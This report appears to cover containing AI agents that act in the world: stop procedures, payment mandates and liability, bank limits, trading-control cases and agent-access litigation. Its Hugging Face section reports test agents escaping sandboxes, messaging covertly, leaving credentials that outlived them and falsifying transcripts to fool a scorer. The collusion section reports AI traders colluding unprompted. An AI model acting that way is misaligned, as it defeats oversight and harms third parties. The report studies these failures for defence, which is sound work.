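The software raises an alarm if Φ never falls over a chosen number of steps and the agent hasn't finished. An agent that is working properly but waiting for a buyer to come back from lunch could also set off the alarm. An agent that efficiently orders the wrong goods wouldn't, because it completes its subtasks.

Staff soon stop reading alarms that are usually false. Suppose a signal fires on 0.5% of harmless calls. With 1,200 calls a day, that is six false alarms. If the hospital pages someone only when two such signals fire on the same call, and the signals are independent, there will be about one false alarm a month. However, this rule misses any fault that sets off only one signal, and a busy day may set off both on a harmless call.

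### How much can happen before the agent stops

The earlier estimate of exposure counted the time until someone notices. The agent can go on spending after that, until its credentials stop working, so a better version is:

possible loss = actions per second × value per action × seconds to detect and revoke

Suppose a faulty agent places a €4,999 order, just below the approval threshold, every second, and the hospital takes 15 minutes to stop it. In that time the agent places 900 orders, worth €4,499,100 in total.

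Someone might take ten of those 15 minutes to see the alarm, three to decide and two to revoke the credentials. If the supplier keeps accepting the old access token for another hour, the agent can place 3,600 more orders, bringing the total to about €22.5 million. The hospital would then gain far more from tokens that expire sooner than from a quicker alarm.

Spending through the API reaches the €60,000 daily cap on unapproved orders after 12 seconds, before anyone could have read the alarm. Even a very good stopping procedure therefore adds little to the protection the cap provides.

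Stopping matters most for actions that the cap doesn't cover. A cancellation costs nothing, for example, so an agent could cancel a day's 200 orders, at one a second, in 3 minutes and 20 seconds without reaching the cap. The hospital could limit cancellations as well, but it can't foresee everything that will need a limit.

### Stopping an agent, step by step

Closing the chat window may not stop anything. The window displays a task that may be running on a server elsewhere, and a browser session can stay signed in after the task ends. Switching off the purchasing agent's process doesn't stop an ordering agent that it has already started, or an order waiting in a queue, or a monthly repeat order that now exists only in the supplier's system. A full stop would go like this:

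1. **Pause the agent.** Staff block all further tool calls in the program that sends them. Asking the model to stop isn't enough, since it may output another call. They also look for half-finished work, such as a cancelled order with no replacement.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** This covers API keys, refresh tokens and browser sessions. If the agent could read other passwords or keys, staff replace those too. They save the logs before wiping any machine.
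3. **Cancel queued work.** This includes unsent orders, scheduled tasks and repeat orders. It also includes requests for approval, which a buyer might otherwise approve on Monday morning.
4. **Find copies and sub-agents.** The record of delegations should list them. Staff compare it with the list of tokens that the issuing server has handed out, in case an agent is missing from the record.
5. **Warn the interface owners.** The hospital gives each supplier the time when the fault began and the affected order numbers, so that the supplier can hold the goods.

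If staff suspect that an attacker controls the hospital's software, they should telephone the suppliers first, because the pause in step one depends on that software. The call is also the only remedy when the hospital's agent has triggered another company's agent, because the hospital can't revoke that agent's credentials.

The person on duty must be allowed to pause the agent without asking a manager. A needless one-hour pause delays about eight orders on a normal day, which is small compared with the figures above. Restarting can require a manager's agreement and an explanation of the fault. The hospital should practise the whole procedure and use the measured time in the exposure calculation, because the assumed 15 minutes may be too short.

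### Restoring and compensating

Before the four o'clock dispatch, the hospital can cancel the glove order and restore the earlier state almost exactly. After that, it can only compensate, perhaps by returning the boxes and paying a fee, but another hospital may already have gone without gloves. If the agent has emailed a supplier's confidential quote to a competitor, the hospital can apologize and ask the competitor to delete the email. It can't restore the earlier state or fully compensate for the disclosure, because the competitor has read the quote.

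Coding agents accidentally deleted production data (the data that a live service runs on) in incidents involving Replit in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026. The two most important controls against such deletions are restricted credentials and separate backups. A credential that works only on test data prevents the agent from deleting production data. If the agent needs access to production data, a backup that its credentials can't reach allows deleted data to be restored.

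Restoring a backup can lead an agent to repeat actions it has already taken. Suppose the hospital backs up its order database at midnight and an agent deletes the database at three in the afternoon. The backup lacks 15 hours of work, or about 125 orders, but the suppliers still have those orders. If the agent starts again from the restored database, it may place all 125 a second time. Staff should keep the agent paused until they have added the missing orders from the audit record and the suppliers' lists.

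### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could find and exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to run it. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They reached the internet through a shared internal service, which they also used to leave messages for each other.

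METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

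Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code inside Hugging Face's production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to such tests.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system that combined several security signals. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents they were.

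OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. They took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders handling the 5 July incident hadn't understood what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alarms had worked at least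 twice, but both times the tests continued or soon restarted.

The alert that finally led to a stop came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents got back online.

| Time in July (UTC) | What OpenAI did | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19th, 12:03 | Received an alert about unusual use of internal credentials | None |
| 19th, 17:37 | Began stopping the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
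| 20th, 00:55 | Deleted an administrator account created the day before | Almost 13 hours |
| 20th | Blocked new runs, connected the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company | 1 day |
| 23rd | Reported all work with the main model's family shut down | 4 days |
| 25th | Stopped all training and use of the main model | 6 days |
| 29th | Found and shut down one more copy from that family | 10 days |

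The agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store in the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs. With no cap, a delay that long would cost the hospital about €100 million at the hypothetical rate of one order a second.

The attack also included actions that outlasted the agents that took them. METR describes automatic triggers that sent information back to the other agents after the agent that set them had ended. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking the old credentials wouldn't have kept them out as long as that key still worked.

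The two investigations disagree about the records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, to fool the test's automatic scorer. These falsifications were small trials, though METR can't rule out larger ones that it missed. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if they mean different things, because an intact log will still record a false result when the agent has tampered with the software that reports results. An operator therefore needs records from a second system as well as a protected log. Matching records from two companies settled this case. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

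Reading so much material quickly takes preparation. Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the task because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits on about 1,300 transcripts and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

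OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under that rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. OpenAI is also building tools to halt runs by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it made that estimate after studying this attack in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different attack.

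Hugging Face restored its systems by closing the flaws and rebuilding the affected machines, and it made the stolen credentials useless by replacing them. It cannot undo the copying of its private code.

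## Bank accounts, payments and financial trading

A transfer to the wrong account can be hard to undo, so a bank's most useful controls apply before the money moves. Suppose the hospital lets its purchasing agent pay suppliers' invoices as well as place orders. The hospital can limit those payments with a payment mandate, which is a payer's advance permission for certain payments. Households give one when they let an electricity company collect its monthly bill from their account.

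### What a payment mandate must state

| Term | The hospital's mandate | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The purchasing account and no other | The agent pays for gloves from the payroll account |
| Payee | Suppliers A and B, at the account numbers on file | A forged invoice redirects the money |
| Amount | €5,000 a payment and €60,000 a day | One misread figure empties the account |
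| Period | Until 31 December, or until the hospital withdraws it | An agent that nobody uses any more can still pay |
| Proof | The finance director's signature, and an invoice number that matches an order | Nobody can show later what the hospital agreed to |

An AI agent booking a trip can't know the hotel in advance, so its mandate has to allow a class of payees, such as hotels in Lisbon. This gives weaker protection than naming a single payee. For example, card networks assign each shop a category code, and a supermarket has the same code whether it sells bread or gift cards, which a thief can easily resell. The spending limit should therefore be lower for broader classes.

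*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, advises companies whose agents make payments to specify how much discretion the agent has over anything the user left open. It adds that a ticked box is not enough to prove authorization, and that the proof should establish what the user reviewed and agreed to, when, and under what conditions.

### How the card networks carry a mandate

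Visa and Mastercard have both built schemes in which the agent never holds the card number. A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The company that offers the agent registers with the network.
2. The user adds a card, proves her identity to her bank and sets conditions, such as a maximum price.
3. The network issues a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent.
4. When the agent finds something to buy, the company compares the purchase with the user's conditions and passes the token to the shop.
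5. The shop's request for payment goes through the network to the user's bank, which can decline it.
6. The company keeps the user's instruction and the details of the purchase in case of a dispute.

According to the alert on Mondaq, Visa makes the company responsible for registering, verifying the user's instruction, enforcing controls that match it and keeping the records. Following these rules protects the company from Visa's fines, but a customer can still sue it for exceeding her instructions.

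The request in step five normally contains the shop's name, its category and the total, but not the items. If the network or the bank knows that the user's limit is $400, it can refuse a $900 payment, but it can't tell that a $380 flight goes to the wrong city. The company that earns money from completed purchases has to check that in step four.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025 with partners including Mastercard and American Express, records the user's mandate in a signed document that others can check. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs conditions beforehand, and the agent can buy only a basket that meets them. The signature proves that the user agreed to the conditions, but if they are loosely worded, someone still has to decide whether the basket meets them.

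### Who bears the loss under US rules

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a flight for up to $400, and it buys one for $900. In the United States, the outcome depends largely on how the agent paid.

If the agent used her bank login, the transfer falls under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. This rule normally limits her loss from an unauthorised transfer, to $50 if she promptly reports a stolen card. But under the definition in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom she gave an "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access, which covers a password. The bank therefore does not have to refund any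 of the $900, even though she set a limit of $400.

The exception also means that she has to tell her bank when she wants to stop the agent. If she tells only the agent's provider, the bank may still treat the next transfer as hers.

If a thief steals a customer's password from the agent provider's computers, the customer can argue that the thief's transfers are unauthorised, because she gave the password only to the provider. The bank's terms may not be able to override that argument. BankersOnline's *Does the bank's EFT disclosure supersede Regulation E?*, a discussion on a forum for bank staff, includes a statement that no agreement may make a consumer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. The post is not a court ruling, but it suggests that a clause making customers liable for everything an agent does is more likely to be enforceable when the agent overspends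 than when a thief uses a stolen password.

If the agent paid with a credit card, Regulation Z applies. Goodwin explains that a card payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means the cardholder led others to believe the agent could act for her, so it arguably covers an agent that broke a private limit of $400. The customer can also dispute goods or services that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. In practice the merchant then loses the money. This gives a customer who simply dislikes what the agent chose a reason to claim that it didn't arrive as agreed.

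Businesses have less protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it. A US hospital whose agent sent €20,000 to a forged account would probably bear the loss if the order carried the right signature, so it has more reason than a consumer to have its own software check the payee's account number.

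| How the agent paid | Who usually bears the loss when it overspends |
|---|---|
| Consumer's bank login | The consumer |
| Consumer's credit card | The consumer, or the merchant if she wins a dispute over the goods |
| Business transfer | The business, if the bank followed the agreed procedure |

In each case the person who loses money may have a claim against the company that offered the agent. Neither the federal rules nor the commercial code settles that claim, so a court would apply general principles of agency and contract law. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves her only one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She never specified that she needed enough time to make the connection, because she assumed the agent would allow for it. Asking her to approve each booking would prevent many such disputes, but would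 also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

### Authentication and liability in the UK

Under UK law, a person proves that she is making a payment through strong customer authentication. This requires at least two independent elements from something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). She must also be aware of the amount and the payee. These requirements are hard to meet when an AI agent buys a flight while its user is asleep, because the agent has no fingerprint and the user is not awake to provide one or check the amount and payee.

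Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes possible ways to comply. The user might authenticate once, when she sets up the agent, which could then pay with tokens derived from that check. She could also add a shop to a list of trusted payees, so that later payments to it need no authentication. Both methods prove that she was present at the start, but she would not learn from them the amount of a payment that the agent chooses three weeks later. A regulator might therefore decide that they satisfy the form of the rule but not its purpose.

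Payment providers in the UK generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that someone who gives an agent £100 a month doesn't authorise any particular payment, which makes it unclear what "unauthorised" means. If the agent spends £140, the user can argue that the last £40 fell outside her permission. If it spends £95 on shoes in the wrong size, her case is weaker because the amount is within the budget. Pinsent Masons suggests that new rules might split authorisation into stages, beginning with the user's permission to act within specified limits.

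Solicitors Journal finds no specific guidance on liability when an AI agent starts a payment, so for now contracts have to settle who is liable. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* warns that the AI provider, the wallet provider, the bank and the shop may each describe themselves in their contracts as minor intermediaries. It recommends that the contracts specify who sets and verifies the mandate, who watches for suspicious behaviour and when the agent must stop.

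### The US banks' restrictions

In October 2026, several large US banks acted without waiting for clearer rules. Meta had launched its personal assistant Muse a few weeks earlier, and customers could give such assistants their banking passwords. The National Law Review describes what four of the banks did.

| Bank | Decision | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | On 13 October, said it would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts | Share read-only data through open banking providers such as Plaid |
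| Charles Schwab | On 16 October, said it blocks outside agents that try to move clients' money, 10 to 20 times a week | Use controlled connections, once Schwab has built them, to read data but not move money |
| Citigroup | On 16 October, said outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Share limited read-only data through certain providers |
| Wells Fargo | Did not block agents, but under terms in force from 24 November treats everything they do as authorised by the customer | Use agents at their own risk, unless the bank ends the access |

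JPMorgan is blocking AI agents, and from January 2027 its terms will treat anything an agent does with a customer's access as authorised. This shifts risk away from the bank if an agent gets past the block. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is also limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI system authorises, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

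More banks changed their terms in November. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi, Citizens and PNC now hold customers responsible for what third-party agents do with the access customers give them. Ally Bank warned its customers by email that AI services could misunderstand instructions and cause large losses. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports the email and adds that such warnings don't automatically override federal consumer protection.

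Schwab plans to offer its read-only connections through MCP. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the protocol itself doesn't make a connection read-only. The restriction will therefore come from the permissions Schwab attaches.

The banks say publicly that they block agents for security, since a bank can't tell an agent with a customer's password from the customer. An expert in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* had built working agents in about ten minutes, and doubted that his own bank's systems could tell their activity from his. Axios reported that some agents had apparently gone beyond their users' instructions, and that some had contacted bank call centres. But the case for the blocks rests mostly on potential harm. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* said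 there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money because of such agents, and Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said it hadn't seen rogue agents on its platforms.

The other explanation is that banks benefit from cheap deposits. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn about $10 a year in a checking account and at least $330 in one of the alternatives. Many people never get round to moving the money, but an agent could move it every night. The National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Albu reports that lenders have raised the prospect with regulators. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is developing its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' idle cash.

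Security is a good reason for banks to refuse to let agents log in with customers' passwords, but a weaker reason to offer agents no other way to pay, since a bank could issue a token limited to, say, $200 a month for existing bills. Unsettled liability and the wish to keep deposits may both explain the delay, although Wells Fargo also has cheap deposits to protect and didn't block agents. The banks' motives will be easier to judge if they start to offer limited tokens. A bank concerned only with security could also let an agent move money between the customer's own accounts, including accounts at other banks, while one that wants to keep deposits would allow bill payments but refuse those transfers.

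A federal rule may eventually decide part of this. In 2024, the CFPB required banks to share account data, free and through a dedicated interface, with third parties that a customer has authorised. A federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the first compliance date, in April 2026, passed without effect. In August, the CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* lists the questions the CFPB has reopened, including whether banks may charge for access and who may act as a customer's representative. The second question matters most for agents, because the answer could let banks deny them access to the data interface as well.

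Even a generous rule would leave some questions about payments unresolved. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* explains that the underlying law covers only access to data. The 2024 rule required banks to share enough information for a third party to start a payment, but left the payment itself to other regulations.

### What the FCA and the OCC expect

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, lets banks decide whether to admit agents. On 24 November 2026, it published its expectations for banks, technology companies and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which The Paypers describes in detail. The FCA expects a bank to work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The bank should also consider whether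 to accept payment instructions from agents, and what liabilities it would take on.

A bank that uses its own agents has to understand how autonomous they are and be able to control their risks in real time, including in a crisis. The bank and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. The National Law Review describes one firm that had to redesign its product because the underlying AI model was retired. Other firms accepted their vendors' assurances without testing them.

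Companies can't avoid financial regulation by calling themselves technology companies. An assistant that only displays a balance may need a different permission from one that pays a bill, arranges a loan or recommends an investment, and an update can change which permission a product needs. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals and prosecute, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. It is also extending its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. A bank might then have to report that an agent tried to send £2 million to the wrong account, even if a limit stopped the payment.

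None of this sets a format for mandates or determines who pays for a mistake. The FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no new requirements, but Jones Day expects examiners to refer to it and lists limits on permitted use and kill switches among the framework's themes (*OCC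 Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*, 2026).

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in US shares, had already illustrated the OCC's point about simple software. On 1 August 2012, the firm's order-routing program, which contained nothing that anyone would now call AI, lost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in an order of October 2013.

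The program took customers' orders, split each into smaller ones and sent those to the market. Knight was updating it for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight hadn't used Power Peg since 2003 but had left it installed. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, without retesting Power Peg. If switched on, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

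In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the reused marker reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. The program turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders, which resulted in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

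From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while the program was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which switched on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse.

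By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. The hospital's formula estimates this kind of exposure, which totaled $6.65 billion. Knight lost only about 7% of that amount because it could close the positions at somewhat worse prices. A hospital with 4,000 boxes of gloves, or a customer whose money has gone to a thief, can't count on recovering as large a share.

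The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared orders about to leave the firm with the orders coming in. A simple count would have caught the fault within moments, since the program was sending far more shares to the market than customers had ordered. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any system that could stop an order. Its main tool for monitoring risk relied on people watching a screen. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

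### Limits before the order

Knight was already subject to a rule written for this kind of failure, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule stopped brokers from letting clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them, as some had done before. The European Union's equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm is RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since 2018.

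| Control | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order | Block orders above a credit or capital limit, orders with a wrong price or size, and duplicates | Limit price, value, volume and the number of messages; halt a strategy that repeats too often until staff restart it |
| Who holds the limits | The broker, under its "direct and exclusive control" | The firm itself; if it lends clients its market access, only the firm may set their limits |
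| Stopping | Doesn't specify a kill function | A kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Immediate reports of completed trades to the broker's surveillance staff | Real-time alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Review | Every year, with a certificate from the chief executive | Every year, with stress tests |

The second row has the clearest lesson for AI agents. A trading client wants its orders to reach the exchange as fast as possible, and checks slow them down. The broker is responsible to the exchange and may have to pay for the client's trades if the client can't, so it has more reason than the client to keep the limit low. If the client could raise its own limit, it might do so on a busy day, when a fault is most dangerous.

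A kill function cancels orders that are still waiting, but it doesn't reverse trades. Knight's orders were turning into trades at an average of about 1,500 a second, so by the time anyone pressed a button, the firm would have had billions of dollars of shares to sell. As with the hospital's daily cap, most of the protection has to come from limits applied before an order is sent.

### Citigroup's basket order

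On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of large UK banks, described what followed in notices published in May 2024.

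Citigroup had limits that no trader could override, and they blocked $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was meant to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Those sales were less than 1% of what the algorithm had received, but they contributed to a brief fall in several markets.

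The system had first displayed a warning window with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed them all without reading further, which the system allowed. The regulators criticised the firm for having no hard limit that would have rejected the whole basket, and for responding slowly to its own monitoring. They fined it £61.6 million in total.

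The 711 warnings are an extreme case of the approval prompts that Claude Code's users click through. The software couldn't have shown a single message saying that the basket was over 7,000 times what the trader intended, because it had no record of his intention. But no trader in that business should sell $444 billion of shares in a day, and a limit on the total could have enforced that without relying on anyone to read a warning.

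The partial block also did harm, because the software removed more than half of the basket and left an order that nobody had intended. Rejecting the whole basket would have been safer, as it would be for the hospital's order of 4,000 boxes.

### What carries over to AI agents

Most of the trading controls don't depend on how the order was generated. A €5,000 limit per payment works the same way whether a person, an old program or a language model chose the amount. A bank could control the limit for its customers' agents, as a broker does for its clients, so that neither a persuasive web page nor an impatient customer could raise it during a task. RTS 6's rule on repetition would also suit the hospital. After, say, 20 similar orders in an hour, the software would stop the agent until a named employee restarted it.

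As American Banker's expert points out, corporate treasury software already gives programs limited, logged authority to move money, so companies can apply much of the same approach to AI agents without waiting for new technology. Consumers have fewer such controls. The US banks that refuse outside agents have built ways to block them, but no way for customers to grant them limited access.

Other parts of the trading model fit agents' purchases less well. A share order has only a few fields, mainly the stock, direction, quantity and price, and software can compare each with current market data. An agent's purchase may depend on details that are harder to check, such as a cancellation policy deep in a website's terms. Share orders also reach an exchange only through a broker or another member, so the check can go in one place. But an agent that can't pay from the bank account may be able to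 use a stored card, a digital wallet or a shop's credit.

Engineers can test a conventional trading program on last year's prices and expect the same results if they repeat the test tomorrow. A language model may respond differently to the same page, and its provider may change or retire it, in which case an annual review would examine a system that no longer exists. The hospital should repeat its tests whenever the model, the tools or the instructions change, and start with small limits each time. Similarly, RTS 6 already requires firms to set limits on what a new trading algorithm can trade when they first release it.

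### When many agents act alike

Limits at each firm also don't prevent harm that many firms cause together. Suppose 50 investment funds use agents built on the same model, and each fund lets its agent sell up to €20 million of shares a day. A false news report leads every agent to sell €10 million within five minutes. No agent exceeds its limit, but together they sell €500 million, and the falling price may lead them to sell more.

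The Bank of England warned in 2025 that widespread use of a few similar models could lead firms to take the same positions and amplify a shock. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, provides some experimental support for this. In its simulated stock market, language models traded with one another and consistently followed the strategies in their instructions, even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira cautions that models which respond alike to similar prompts could destabilise a real market. The size of the danger depends on how many real funds would use similar models and instructions, which a simulation can't establish.

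Agents can also keep prices away from their competitive level without an agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several well-informed traders were reinforcement-learning programs, which try actions and repeat those that earn more. Trading heavily on good information moves the price and reveals the information to everyone, so the traders earn more as a group if each trades less heavily. The programs learned to do this, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

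The programs got there in two ways. In some markets, they learned something like a threat. If the price suggested that one of them had traded heavily, the others traded heavily too for a while, and everyone's profits fell. For example, with invented numbers, if restraint earns each trader 10 a round, and trading heavily earns 15 once followed by two rounds of punishment at 6 each, then over three rounds a trader who trades heavily gets 15 + 6 + 6 = 27, while one who holds back gets 30. In other markets, the programs tried heavy trading early on, lost money by bad luck and never tried it again. Since they all learned in the same flawed way, they all ended up trading too little without any threat.

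Language models may need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and small changes to the wording of their instructions changed how far above it they went. The models were running shops in a simple simulation, not trading stocks, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common.

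Competition law deals poorly with this because it usually depends on finding an agreement, and the companies may not have exchanged any messages. A per-call check can't detect it either, because an agent that holds back sends fewer and smaller orders than its limit allows. An exchange or a market regulator is better placed to detect it because it can see orders from many firms. It could test whether prices move towards competitive levels when a new trader arrives with a different model. For a sudden rush of selling, exchanges already have circuit breakers, which suspend trading by both people and machines when a price moves too far too quickly. No trader can switch them off.

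## Shopping, procurement and supply chains

Shops have less obvious reason than banks to turn away AI agents, because an agent making a purchase brings them a sale. Amazon nevertheless went to court to keep out Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express, the case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally enter online platforms.

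### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon says that before it sued Perplexity, it told the company that agents must act openly in its store and that Comet had no permission to shop there (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got round it.

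In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet was hiding from its systems and that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. It also complained that Comet's users lost useful features, such as the option to add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that passwords stay on the user's own machine and that Amazon mainly wants to show people advertisements. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it is developing its own shopping assistants (Insurance Journal, 2025).

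Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the resulting loss must total at least $5,000 in a year.

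In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". In her view, a customer's consent couldn't replace the shop's. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold the same month (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). The injunction never took effect, so Comet could keep shopping on Amazon (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

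On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Their decision depended on how a request reached Amazon. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI lawsuits, quotes their description, which comes to four steps:

1. The user asks Comet's agent to find a product on Amazon.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
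3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser, running on the user's computer, contacts Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court took "access" in the CFAA to mean entering a computer system, and held that only a person or a company can do that. It called the agent "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's site with the agent's help. Amazon's instruction to Perplexity to stay out was therefore irrelevant.

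An earlier case had seemed to favour Amazon, with the Ninth Circuit holding a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court in that case had focused on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers. The judges also pointed out that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, a customer might have faced criminal charges for using a shopping assistant.

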